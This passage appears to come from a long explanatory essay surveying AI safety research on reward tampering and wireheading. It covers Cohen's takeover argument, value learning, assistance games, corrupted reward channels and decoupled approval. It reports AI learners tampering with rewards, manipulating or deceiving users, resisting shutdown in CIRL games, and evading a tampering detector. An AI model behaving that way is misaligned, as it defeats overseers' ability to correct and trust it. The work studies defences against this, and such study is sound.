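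He sees no natural point at which the learner would stop. If it could reduce the chance of ever losing its maximum reward from one in a million to one in ten million, perhaps by building a defence against comets, it would do so, because nothing in its reward penalises the effort.

All this assumes that control is possible, and a designer could try to make it impossible. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes wireheading from other reward hacking, in which the measurement works as designed but captures the goal badly. For wireheading specifically, the paper calls for architectures in which agents do not control their reward signals and cannot gain control of them. The second condition is much harder to meet than the first if the learner knows about computers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* lists cyberattack skills as one route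 to reward tampering, because they could let an AI take over the machine it runs on.

Even very simple learners may take control of their reward when they can easily do so. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested agents in small grid worlds, using a bounded reward tied to keeping an internal need satisfied. In a key-and-door task, the agents solved 71 of 80 runs. When they were given an extra action that tampered with the reward, they solved 2 of 80 on the same random seeds. In a harder task, successes fell from 20 out of 20 to none, though the experimenters had expected six. However, the experimenters had built the tampering action into the world, so the agents could find it by trial and error. The result supports the claim that learners will use an available shortcut, but it doesn't show whether a learner would work out that its reward comes through a camera and look for a way to block it.

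People would resist a learner that tried to seize the channel permanently, so the argument needs the assumption about weaker opponents. Cohen imagines a contest over energy, where the learner wants all of it to guard its reward and people want some of it to grow food. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares such contests to playing a modern chess program, where a human can't foresee the program's moves but can be sure of losing. The assumption wouldn't apply if nobody ever built a learner that much more capable than its opponents. Cohen thinks it extremely unlikely that this level of capability is out of reach, though he allows that reaching it might take another eighty years.

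People might also recruit AI defenders. Cohen doubts that this would help, because defenders trained by reward would try to control their own channels, and the advanced learner could offer them that control if they stayed out of the way. Two evenly matched AIs could share the comet defence. If a designer gave one of them the goal of thwarting the other, the balance would last only until either gained an advantage. For instance, if both could act only by sending text to people, the one that lost people's trust would lose nearly all its influence.

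### Designs that break an assumption

The conclusion depends on all six assumptions, so a designer can try to build a learner for which one of them is false. Cohen recommends looking for new safety ideas this way, and he and his co-authors examined several existing proposals with the assumptions in mind.

A myopic learner cares only about the next few rewards. Testing takes up a larger share of the time it cares about, so with five steps ahead, the formula above requires p to exceed 30%. Taking over the world in an hour is also hard, but a learner that cares only about the next hour might be able to break the clock that ends the hour, so the designer has to ask how long that would take. Cohen's stronger version seals the learner in a room with the operator who rewards it. The learner can only display text to the operator, and it stops caring about reward when the operator leaves or anything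 breaches the room. It can learn from all earlier sessions while caring only about the current one. It might still flatter or deceive the operator, but it has no reason to plan for anything after she leaves. The drawback is that its useful work is limited to what one person can understand.

A risk-averse learner keeps every model that explains its past observations reasonably well and judges each plan by whichever model predicts the worst outcome. Cohen built this learner to break the assumption about rational planning. If it is pessimistic enough, at least one model will predict that a radically new plan ends badly, so it avoids the plan. When every option looks bad, it asks a human mentor to act for it. Cohen has shown that such a learner eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and he expects it could do better. The degree of pessimism the designer picks determines how much better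 it does and how safely.

Imitation avoids the incentive, since an imitator predicts what a person would do and no person has ever taken over the world. Cohen prefers this option, although he acknowledges that not everyone in AI safety believes advanced imitators would be safe. A pure imitator is limited to roughly what people can do. Quantilization is meant to go further by imitating a person on a good day, for example by choosing among the 10% of the person's possible actions with the highest expected reward.

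Cohen worries about how quantilization handles the imitator's uncertainty. In an unfamiliar situation, a sensible imitator gives some small probability to actions that no person would take, because it can't exclude them. If it gives one of them a probability of one in a million, a quantilizer that selects the best one in a trillion can choose that action freely, and has become an ordinary maximiser.

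Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, developed this worry into a formal result about how language models are trained. Developers commonly add a penalty, the KL divergence, that grows as the trained model's behaviour moves away from a trusted base model's. The paper shows that when the base is a Bayesian imitator, developers cannot rely on the penalty to control an advanced learner. This is less surprising given that always choosing an action to which the base gives a probability of one in a million adds only about 20 bits of divergence. The paper's experiments with a language model suggest that the theory is relevant in practice, though the systems of the time were too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. The paper proposes replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do", so that the learner avoids whatever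 the trusted person might refuse to do.

In the abstract of his March 2026 talk *The loss of control of AI*, Cohen (2026) still named pessimism, imitation and myopia as solutions. He added that they appear to unavoidably reduce a system's capability, and argued that countries would therefore have to coordinate to prevent a race to the bottom. On that view, incentives are part of the remaining obstacle, since a developer who adopts a safe design falls behind one who doesn't.

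### Does a capable learner have to want the reward?

The assumptions describe what a learner can work out and do, but critics have mostly asked what it would want. One reason for doubt is that evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet people became clever without making that their aim. Cohen said on the Hear This Idea podcast that evolution is a slow and weak optimiser which has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks. A reinforcement learning algorithm with a model of the world can train a policy on imagined situations before they occur, so he expects it to be much faster than evolution at eliminating policies that neglect reward. This answers the objection from evolution, but leaves open how thoroughly training would eliminate such policies in a given system.

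The AI researcher Alex Turner raises another doubt by claiming that reward is not the optimisation target of trained systems. Cohen replies with his series of video games. He argues that a learner facing one new game after another must treat something it observes, such as the score, as information about what it should do. He finds it implausible that a learner could collect reward far better than any person without trying to. He accepts that a narrow system may "just want" to win at chess, but he describes such a system as a learner with an enormous bias towards one model of reward, and the designer has to explain where that bias came from.

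The critics' best examples involve people. A monk may work out that a drug would feel better than any meditation and refuse it because it would change what he cares about. Someone playing a video game may study the score closely, revise her idea of success whenever the score changes, and still have no interest in points gained by editing the score file. Cohen has answered that a learner's deeper motive makes no difference if it uses reward to learn what success is and then pursues success. But when the player could forge the score, which is the one moment that matters here, she behaves differently from a reward maximiser.

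She shows that a capable learner can treat reward as informative without treating every reward as worth having, which is hypothesis C. Her example doesn't show that training by reward would produce such a learner. Cohen thinks that people ignore shortcuts of this kind largely because of innate drives, which they didn't learn from rewards during their lifetimes. If he is right, a designer who wants a learner like the honest player has to find a way to build in counterparts to those drives.

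## Does it help to treat reward as evidence of what is good?

A designer could try to build a learner like the honest player by having it infer what is good from the rewards it receives and then pursue that. The learner needs a rule for inferring values from rewards, and some rules give it a reason to tamper with that evidence.

### Value reinforcement learning

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines a learner that tries to maximise a utility function, u, which assigns each state of the world a number for how good it is. The learner doesn't know the true utility function, so it gives each candidate a probability and updates those probabilities using the reward it receives. It takes a single action, which leads to a state, s. A person observes s and sends a reward equal to its true utility. The learner receives a number, r, which differs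 from what the person sent if the action interfered with the sensor.

The learner has two sets of probabilities. P contains its forecasts of states and rewards. Q contains its beliefs about which utility function is true. The value of an action a is

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) · P(r | s) · Q(u | s, r) · u(s)

summed over all states, rewards and utility functions. The learner considers each state and reward that the action might bring, works out what it would then believe about the true utility function, and scores the state by those beliefs.

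On its own, this formula makes no difference. A reward of 1 in state s leaves only the utility functions that give s the value 1, so the learner always ends up valuing the state at exactly the reward it received. Every action then has the same value as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Everitt and Hutter illustrate the problem with a chess player that can either reach a neutral position or lose, and that considers two utility functions:

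| | Probability | Neutral position | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing is bad | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| Losing is good | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the player loses on purpose and fixes its sensor at 1. A reward of 1 after a loss fits only the second function, so the player would become certain that losing is good. It therefore values this plan at 1 and the neutral position at 0, so it prefers to create evidence for the goal that is easier to reach.

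Everitt and Hutter prevent this with a constraint. The learner may take an action only if, in every state the action could lead to,

P(r | s) = Q(r | s) for every reward r

where Q(r | s) is the total probability of the utility functions that give s the value r. In the rigged loss, the player forecasts a reward of 1 with certainty, but the only function that values a loss at 1 has a probability of 1/3. The two sides disagree, so the player may not take the action. For the actions that remain, the formula simplifies to

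V(a) = Σ P(s | a) · Q(u) · u(s)

which no longer contains the reward. An honest loss is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, and the player prefers the neutral position. It still learns from the reward it actually receives, but it can't raise an action's value by expecting the action to shift its beliefs in a convenient direction. Everitt and Hutter compare this to a fridge: deciding to look inside shouldn't make milk more likely, though seeing milk should.

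The designer doesn't have to list the possible forms of tampering, because the test uses only the learner's own probabilities. Some harmless tampering passes the test. For instance, the player may fix its sensor at 0 in the neutral position, where both functions predict a 0 anyway, but it gains nothing by this. In a toy experiment with 20 states, which combined five situations with four sensor settings, an ordinary reinforcement learner always chose the sensor setting that showed the maximum reward. The constrained learner had to choose from a list of states, and under most parameter values the list contained only states with a working sensor.

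These results cover a learner that acts once, and Everitt and Hutter left the extension to longer tasks open. The results also assume that P and Q agree whenever the sensor works. This is a problem when the household robot's user sends a 1 for a dry fern with misted leaves and the signal arrives intact. If the robot predicts that 1, Q has to match the prediction, so the robot must already assign a high probability to such a fern being good. The constraint guards against corruption of the reward between the user and the robot, but it relies on the user's judgement being right. Everitt and Hutter also note that some utility functions directly favour a tampered sensor, so the designer has to exclude those from the candidates by other means.

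### The easy and the hard wireheading problem

Observation-utility agents leave the reward out of planning from the start. Suppose a designer writes a program that scores the fern by how wet its roots are. She could put the program in a box that sends the score to the robot as a reward. The robot would predict the box's output after each plan, and its best plan would be to rewrite the program to always output 1.

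She could also make the program part of the planning itself. The robot then predicts what the world will be like after each plan and runs its present program on that prediction. If watering leaves the roots wet nine times out of ten, the plan to water scores 0.9. A plan to rewrite the program leaves the roots dry, so it scores 0, whatever the rewritten program would output. The robot has no reason to carry it out. Alignment researchers call this the easy wireheading problem, because a change of design solves it. (The program must score the predicted roots. If it scored the predicted camera image, the robot could hold a photograph of a healthy fern in front of the lens.)

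The solution requires a program that computes what the user wants, and nobody knows how to write one for most of the things people care about. The designer might instead use the user's judgement and define utility as her satisfaction when she comes home. An observation-utility agent would protect this goal from any change. It would also tell her that the fern is thriving instead of watering it, because that satisfies her with less work. The hard wireheading problem is that when human judgement defines the utility, manipulating the human serves the agent's present utility function. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) treats changes to the reward function and tampering with people's feedback as separate problems for much the same reason.

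The robot could instead ask the user what she thinks of each plan before acting on it. She would reject a plan to mislead her if she understood it, which helps with simple lies about ferns. But she could approve a harmful plan that is too complicated for her to follow, like those in the SmartVault.

### Learning what to value without steering the lesson

The robot could also treat the user's judgement as evidence about an unknown utility function. Daniel Dewey proposed a learner of this kind in 2011. As *Value learners & wireheading* describes it, the learner considers every possible future history of its actions and observations, and scores each one by the utility functions it would consider probable if that history came about:

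V(a) = Σ P(h | a) · P(u | h) · u(h)

where h is a history. The post explains why the learner has to use its future beliefs, with the example of a drone that can deliver a sandwich to a customer's home or workplace. If its present utility function gives it no reason to prefer either place, that function will see no benefit in a plan that gets the sandwich to the right one.

A learner that judged everything by its present utility function might even resist being taught. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, points out that most values would lead an agent to prevent changes to them, since it would stop serving its present values if it acquired different ones. Dewey's learner doesn't have this problem, but it can have a reason to choose what it learns.

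For example, suppose the robot gives equal probability to two goals, that the user wants her fern to grow and that she wants it tidy. Achieving the goal she actually has is given a value of 1, and achieving the other a value of 0. The robot can make the fern grow with a probability of 0.6 and can always make it tidy. If it asks a neutral question and she answers truthfully, its expected value is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8. But it could instead ask, "You'd like it tidy, wouldn't you?", knowing that she always says yes to such questions. If it takes every answer at face value when it updates, it will become certain that she wants a tidy fern, so it calculates an expected value of 1 for asking the leading question.

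A better rule removes the incentive by making the robot take into account that she would have said yes either way. The robot then learns nothing from her answer. It still has even odds and can expect only 0.5 from tidying, so the neutral question is the better choice. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* calls a learning process uninfluenceable if it works like this kind of Bayesian updating, and concludes that nobody can manipulate such a process, which means the learner can't choose the goal it is learning about.

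The better rule needs a model of how the user's answers depend on what she wants and on how the robot asks. The robot can observe its questions and her answers but not what she wants, so it has to get part of the model from somewhere other than the data.

### Splitting behaviour into wants and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, show how much the data leave open. They describe a person by a reward function R, which expresses what she wants, and a planner p, which turns what she wants into behaviour. The planner includes all her biases and lapses. Applying p to R has to yield her policy π, meaning what she does in every situation:

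p(R) = π

They then give the observer perfect knowledge of π, so that no further observation of her could help. Even then, for every possible R there is a planner that makes the equation true. Suppose the fern's owner waters it on most days and forgets when she is busy. All the following descriptions predict exactly the same behaviour:

| What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| A healthy fern | Sensibly, with lapses on busy days |
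| A dead fern | Against her own wishes, with the same lapses |
| To do exactly what she does, including forgetting | Perfectly |
| To avoid exactly what she does | As badly as possible |
| Nothing | By habit, whatever she wants |

Most people would choose the first description, but they would do so because of what they already believe about people. The last three are degenerate because they copy her behaviour and add a trivial explanation for it.

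The same result covers rewards, since pressing a button is one of her actions. The description of her as a perfect planner implies that every press is correct, including the press for misted leaves. This is very close to the user-reward hypothesis. The first description, like the intended hypothesis, allows for presses that don't serve what she wants.

A preference for simple explanations favours the wrong theories here, although it usually helps when many theories fit the data. Every description has to reproduce her behaviour. The degenerate descriptions need only a few extra lines of code to do this, such as "the reward is 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else". A reasonable description also has to specify where her behaviour falls short of what she wants, and human mistakes are complicated. If the degenerate descriptions add 100 bits to the length of her policy and the reasonable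 one adds 1,000, a prior that halves with each bit favours each degenerate description by 2⁹⁰⁰ to 1. The description in which she wants a dead fern and works against her own wishes is about as long as the reasonable one, because reversing both what she wants and how she acts on it takes little more than two minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove a formal version of this, assuming that her mistakes are hard to describe even for someone who already knows her policy. They acknowledge that the result could fail if there were a simple way to infer her mistakes from her behaviour. They also give a lower bound on worst-case regret, where regret is how far an assistant's policy falls short, in a new environment, of the best policy for what the person really wants. Whatever policy the assistant chooses, its worst-case regret is at least half the greatest regret any policy could have, and observing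 the person can't improve this bound. The bound covers all possible wants, including absurd ones, so it doesn't predict how an assistant with sensible assumptions would do.

They call such assumptions normative assumptions. In their example, a contestant in a spelling bee gets a letter wrong, curses, blushes and looks at the floor. An observer who assumes that embarrassment is a sign of having missed a goal can infer that she wanted to spell the word correctly. The observer can't learn this assumption from her behaviour alone, because the blush is also behaviour and, like the rest, fits every description. The designer also has to stop the learner from treating the sign as the goal, or the learner may try to minimise embarrassment instead.

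Restricting the possible planners is another assumption, and it can work well. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss earlier research that inferred people's taste in restaurants by considering only six types of planner, such as one that a nearby doughnut shop can divert from its plans. None of the six worked against its own wishes, so the researchers didn't have to rule out that possibility. People constantly make similar assumptions about one another and often agree about what counts as a mistake, which gives Armstrong and Mindermann some hope that a small set of assumptions could help a lot. Once a few assumptions are in place, simplicity does help, because it is simpler to suppose that most blushes mean the same thing.

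### Modelling what the evaluator believes

If the robot knew what the fern's owner believed when she rewarded misted leaves, it could treat her reward as a judgment of the fern she thought she saw. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, work out when knowing an evaluator's beliefs is enough to recover what the evaluator values.

In Lang and Forré's theory, the evaluator cares about certain features of what happened, each with a weight. The true value of a course of events, its return, is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights. Her feedback is the same sum, calculated from the features she believes are present. They assume that the learner knows the list of features, how they relate to events, and what she believes after each observation, but not the weights.

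Take two features, wet roots and fresh leaves, with weights w₁ and w₂. From the doorway, the fern's owner believes that the roots are wet whenever the leaves look fresh. She sends a 1 for a fresh-looking fern and a 0 for a drooping one, which tells the robot only that

w₁ + w₂ = 1

A misted fern has fresh leaves and dry roots, so its true return is w₂, which could still be anything. Then one evening she pushes a finger into the soil under a misted fern, finds it dry and sends a 0. She now believes the leaves are fresh and the roots are dry, so w₂ = 0 and therefore w₁ = 1. The robot can now infer that a misted fern is worth nothing, even on evenings when she doesn't check and sends a 1.

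In general, the remaining ambiguity consists of all the changes to the weights that would alter the true return of some course of events without altering any of the user's feedback. If there are no such changes, her feedback identifies the return. This is guaranteed if, for every possible course of events, the features that were really present equal some weighted combination of the features she believed were present on various occasions, so she doesn't have to be right every time.

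Lang and Forré give the example of a person who evaluates code and never notices a security vulnerability. Her feedback is compatible with any weight on vulnerabilities, even a positive one, so a learner might infer that she likes them. If she evaluates one more piece of code and notices its vulnerability, her feedback determines all the weights, although she still misjudges the earlier piece.

In the fern example, this learner does better than one that takes each reward at face value. But it does so by knowing what she believed, which can't be determined from a record of rewards and sense-data. Another model, in which she cares only about her own impression of the fern, also fits every evening, including the one with the finger. Lang and Forré make a related point about a model with a single feature, goodness, which can fit any feedback. Knowing how much goodness each course of events really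 contains would already mean knowing the answer.

The paper doesn't assume that designers will know an evaluator's beliefs exactly. It proves that a broader model can replace the true one if the broader model can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true one can, and has no ambiguity. The broader model always has at least as much ambiguity as the true one, so a designer who makes it broader to be safe may need more varied feedback. The paper is theoretical, and its proposal to build such models from large pretrained networks is preliminary.

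### Assistance games

An assistance game builds uncertainty about the user's goal into the task. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced these games in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A human and an assistant share one utility function, but only the human knows it. The assistant observes what she does, infers what she wants, and tries to bring it about.

The main safety argument is that an assistant that is uncertain about what is good has a reason to let a human switch it off. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes a game in which the assistant can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the human decide. Suppose there is a 60% probability, by the assistant's estimate, that repotting the fern is worth 10, and a 40% probability that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the assistant proposes the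 action to a human who always decides correctly, she approves it in the good case and switches the assistant off in the bad one. Proposing is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, which gives the assistant an incentive to leave her the switch.

This depends on her being right. Suppose she makes the wrong decision 10% of the time and the assistant is 95% sure that repotting is good. Acting at once is now worth 9, while asking is worth 0.95 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.1 × 10 = 8.5, so the assistant repots the fern without asking. More worryingly, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an assistant that wants to serve an irrational person's preferences as well as possible gains by taking control away from her. It may even act on an unlikely account of her preferences if manipulating her would make them very easy to satisfy. For instance, suppose leaving her alone is worth 10, while manipulating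 her is worth 9.95 if her original preferences count and 100 if the new ones do, which the assistant considers 1% likely. Manipulation then has an expected value of about 10.85.

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* finds that longer games also cause problems. If the assistant has 99 rounds left and another action to suggest, it won't switch off when the human tells it to, because it might still learn that the other action is good. Giving the human a third answer, "wait", solves this, since she can then reserve "off" for cases in which no action is worth taking. Asking also takes up her time, so the assistant will sometimes act without asking. In the post's examples, the assistants mostly pause or wait for more information when the human objects, and are unlikely to carry out the plan she has just rejected.

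Cohen and colleagues also have concerns about inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour. Their argument covers any observation that informs an agent about its goal, not only reward. In an assistance game, the assistant learns about its goal from the user's actions, which it observes through a camera or a keyboard. It could then model the goal as depending on what she does (the distal model) or on what the camera records her doing (the proximal model). An assistant that came to favour the proximal model might show the camera a video of a contented user.

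A defender can reply that this misdescribes the game. The user's goal is a fact about her, and no recording changes it. An assistant that stages a video knows it did so and learns nothing about her, just as the leading question taught the robot nothing under the better rule. On this basis, *AssistanceZero* (2025) claims that assistance games resolve the incentives for deception that arise in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Its method combines planning with a neural network that predicts the human's actions and the rewards, and it handled a task in Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. This result is a good answer to the worry that assistance games work only in tiny examples, but it doesn't test what happens when an assistant far more capable than its user has the wrong model of her.

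The reply works only if the assistant interprets her actions correctly, and the designer usually fixes that interpretation in advance. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), for example, fixes a policy for the user in order to solve the game from the assistant's side. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that the assistant's beliefs depend on the human's whole policy, because it determines how probable each of her actions is under each goal. This link between goals and actions is Armstrong and Mindermann's planner. An assistant with the wrong planner can watch her forever and become more and more certain of the wrong goal.

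An assistant with the right model may still behave in ways people don't expect. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) studied games in which the human and the assistant each see only part of the situation. They proved that an optimal assistant must sometimes interfere with what the human observes, even if she plays optimally. The assistant does this to serve their shared goal, not to manipulate her for a goal of its own, but a user who found her assistant hiding things from her would have trouble telling which it was doing.

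In the discussion under *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, one commenter argues that human irrationality is mostly harmless if the assistant knows exactly how the human is irrational, and that the danger comes from a wrong model of her. Someone replies that removing every error from such a model is impossible in practice, and suggests using several models at once. That would make the assistant more cautious, but it would still need assumptions about which models to include and how her behaviour should count for or against them. The first commenter also observes that in an assistance game, the user's behaviour can correct the assistant's beliefs about her goal, but not the assumptions it uses to interpret that behaviour.

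## Does it help to change which rewards the learner receives?

Misting makes the fern's leaves look fresh, which misleads the owner, and the robot receives feedback on misting only on days when it has misted. That feedback is therefore never reliable, however carefully the robot interprets it. A designer could arrange for the robot to receive feedback on misting on a different day, when the leaves don't look fresh and so can't mislead the owner.

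### True reward and observed reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give every state of the world two rewards. The true reward measures how good the state is by the designer's standards. The observed reward is the number the learner receives there. A corruption function, C, turns one into the other:

observed reward in s = C(s, true reward in s)

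The corruption function C leaves the reward unchanged where the reward channel works. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so in that state C turns every true reward into 1. The definition covers any cause of a difference between the true and observed rewards, including a faulty scoring program, a deceived supervisor and deliberate wireheading. Corruption is harder to deal with than random noise because noise averages out over many days, while the shower gives a 1 every time.

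The measure of success is again regret, this time counted in true reward. Everitt and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem for learners that can't rule out any true reward function or any corruption function. For every policy,

worst-case regret ≥ ½ × worst-case regret of the worst possible policy

Suppose the robot either waters the roots or mists the leaves each day. A watered fern takes until the next morning to perk up, so in the evening the user sends a 0 after watering and a 1 after misting. Two of the worlds that fit these rewards are:

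| | True reward for watering | True reward for misting |
|---|---|---|
| Both rewards are accurate | 0 | 1 |
| Both rewards are corrupt | 1 | 0 |

The robot receives the same numbers in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If it waters on a share x of the days, it loses x per day in the first world and 1 − x in the second. The larger loss is at least ½, and it equals ½ only if the robot waters half the time, for instance by tossing a coin and ignoring its rewards. The worst policy loses 1 per day in one of the worlds, so the best policy only halves the worst-case loss.

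The reasoning extends to any number of states. Any world has a mirror image, in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function changes so that the learner receives the same numbers. If a policy collects a total true reward of G over t days in the original, it collects t − G in the mirror image. Its regret is Gmax − G in the original and G − Gmin in the mirror image, where Gmax and Gmin are the most and the least that any policy could collect in the original. The two regrets add up to Gmax − Gmin for every policy, so one of them must be at least half that.

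Armstrong and Mindermann's bound has the same factor of a half, and it also covers absurd possibilities. Everitt and colleagues don't find their theorem surprising, but take it as a reason to state exactly how observed rewards are supposed to be connected to true ones.

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" assumes that the designer has made certain states safe, such as the laboratory where the robot was built, and that at most q of the other states are corrupt. The paper proves that, even then, there are problems in which a learner that uses reward only as evidence of the true reward does as badly as one that simply pursues reward. Both lose 1 − 1/n of reward per step in the long run, where n is the number of states, so with a hundred states they lose 0.99 out of a possible 1. This can happen even when good states are plentiful and the learner can reach any state and stay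 there. The evidence-based learner cannot tell which states are corrupt, so it picks the observed reward for which it expects the highest true reward and heads for a state that offers it, which may be a corrupt one.

A designer who can't get better feedback can still limit the damage with a form of quantilization, in which the learner picks a random state whose observed reward is above some threshold and stays there. If only 0.1% of states are corrupt and good ones are common, the learner's average regret is at most about 0.06. In a small grid world with one corrupt tile, an ordinary learner observed an average reward of 0.92 while its true reward was 0.01. A quantilizing learner observed about the same reward and had a true reward of 0.77, though this varied a lot between runs. It does better because its random choice often misses the corrupt tile, even though it hasn't learned which tile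 that is.

### Reports from other situations

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner observes a state's reward only while it is in that state. If the state corrupts the reward, the learner gets no other evidence to contradict the false value. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, in which the learner can receive information about one state's reward while it is in another state.

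Suppose that every evening the robot's user scores all three things that can happen to the fern, whichever one happened that day. The robot knows that at most one of the three situations corrupts what it hears.

| Fern that day | Score for watering | Score for misting | Score for neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watered | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Misted | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neglected | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On a misting day, the user sees fresh leaves and gives misting a 1. On the other days, she thinks of a fern with dry roots and gives misting a 0. Two of the three reports give misting a 0, so the robot can conclude that misting is worth 0. An ordinary learner would see only the diagonal of the table, which has 1 for watering, 1 for misting and 0 for neglect. If at most one of those numbers is wrong, there are four possible sets of true rewards, and misting is good in three of them.

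If q states are corrupt, the general theorem requires that the learner can get reports about each state either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. With only 2q reports, half could be false, but one more guarantees that most are accurate. If this requirement holds and the learner can always get from any state to any other, the average regret of the evidence-based learner falls to zero over time.

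Sources of feedback differ in how easily they meet the conditions. Everitt and colleagues consider stories, which can describe any situation and reach the learner almost anywhere, so the learner may hear about each state while in many other states. A supervisor can give careful evaluations when the learner is back in the laboratory, so these reports come from a safe state. Inverse reinforcement learning is a borderline case, because a person's action mostly gives information about the states she could soon reach.

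Their example of this last problem bears on the dispute about assistance games. An assistant misreads the human's action in one of two states, so she always appears to choose to stay there. It would observe the same thing whether she likes the state or it is misreading her. If the assistant considers misreading her less likely than reading her correctly, it concludes that she likes the state and stays there permanently, with the maximum regret. It didn't stage any evidence, so knowing its own actions wouldn't have prevented the mistake.

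The vote also depends on the reports going wrong independently. Suppose the user believes that fresh leaves always mean wet roots, and the robot asks about misting by sending her a photograph of a misted fern. She approves on every kind of day, so the whole column for misting reads 1 and the vote is unanimous but wrong. Adding more situations doesn't help, because the same deceived person answers in each of them, and every new report also comes from a corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a learner can't distinguish a world without corruption from one in which every state is corrupt in a consistent way. They consider their assumption natural for faulty sensors, but think that errors of human judgement probably need different assumptions.

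Where the assumption does hold, decoupled feedback rules out a simple form of the user-reward hypothesis, that a situation is good if the robot receives a 1 while in it. Misting could be good only if both zeros in its column were wrong, and the robot knows that at most one situation is corrupt. A learner that pursues its estimate of the true reward then has no reason to seek out the situation that inflates the reward. But the hypothesis "whatever the user calls good in most situations is good" fits all nine entries. It would mislead the robot only if the robot could change what she says in most situations, and the limit on corruption rules this out by assumption.

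### Scoring an action the robot didn't take

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, apply the same idea to single actions. Their user gives approval, a score for an action that already takes its later consequences into account, so the learner only has to care about the next score. At each step the learner draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one of them, a, and asks the user about the other, k. Then it updates its policy with the score for k:

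θ ← θ + α · d · ∇ log π(k | s)

Here s is the current situation, π(k | s) is the probability the policy gives to k, θ is the set of adjustable numbers that determine the policy, α is a small step size, and d is the score received. The gradient, ∇, is the direction to change θ to make k more likely. The higher the score, the further the update moves θ in that direction. When k = a, this is an ordinary policy-gradient method.

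Suppose the robot waters the fern half the time and otherwise tampers with the phone, adding 10 points to whatever score arrives that evening. The user's real approval is 1 for watering and 0 for tampering.

| | Score when asked about watering | Score when asked about tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Robot watered | 1 | 0 |
| Robot tampered | 11 | 10 |
| Average | 6 | 5 |

A learner that always asks about the action it took would compare 1 for watering with 10 for tampering, and would tamper more and more. With independent draws, the extra 10 points raise the average reward for both questions equally. Watering stays ahead by 1, the difference in the user's real approval, so on average the update favours watering.

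The proof for the general case is short. Write the score as d = δ + c, where δ is the user's real approval of k and c is whatever the tampering adds. Since c depends only on the action taken, and k is independent of that action, the contribution of c to the average update is

(average of c) × (average of ∇ log π(k | s))

The second average is always zero because the probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1, so they can't all rise together. The average update is therefore the same as if the channel had not been changed.

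This partly solves the problem with punishment, which was that a 0 for successful tampering never reaches the learner. The user can now send a 0 for tampering on a day when the robot hasn't tampered, and she doesn't have to recognise tampering when it happens.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D environment that represents feedback with physical objects. The distance between two blocks encodes each score, and the learner can push the blocks. In the main task, the learner collects small apples worth 1 each, then unlocks a door to reach a large one worth 10, which ends the episode. The experimenters counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

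| Learner | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary learner with a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |

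(Q-learning estimates a score for each action and mostly picks the highest. Its decoupled version also has to correct for asking about some actions more often than others. Without the correction, tampering rose from 12% to 19%.)

Most of the reduction in tampering came before decoupling. The tampering rate fell from 78% to 26% or 18% when learners optimized only the next approval score, since they had no incentive to travel to the blocks and tampered only when they came across them on the way to the apples. Decoupling cut the remaining tampering by more than half, and with policy gradients it brought the rate down to that of a learner with a secure channel.

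The detector is an example of what goes wrong when trainers punish the tampering they can see. It was a neural network trained on labelled examples, and it caught every episode in which a separate learner tampered. But the learner that trained against it evaded it by alternating between the two blocks and moving each a little at a time. That learner tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The approval in these experiments came from a network, not from people. The network had learned the task with access to the true rewards, so it was unusually well informed. A real user would have to imagine the results of actions that were never taken, which Uesato and colleagues accept may be harder than judging what did happen. If the fern's owner wrongly believes that misting is good for ferns, she will approve of it whether or not the robot has just done it.

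The proof also assumes that tampering changes all scores by the same amount. It doesn't cover what Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the score for the action itself. Manipulating people often works like this. Suppose that instead of fiddling with the phone, the robot can give a talk that persuades the user that such talks are valuable. The user always gives watering a 1, but she gives talks a 10 on evenings after a talk and a 0 on other evenings. If the robot gives a talk with probability p, the average score for talks is 10p, which exceeds the score for watering when p is above 10%. Below that, training makes talks rarer. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a similar guarantee may hold when such actions are rare enough, but they left the question open. A talk that permanently changed the user's mind would be more dangerous, since one success would affect every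 later score.

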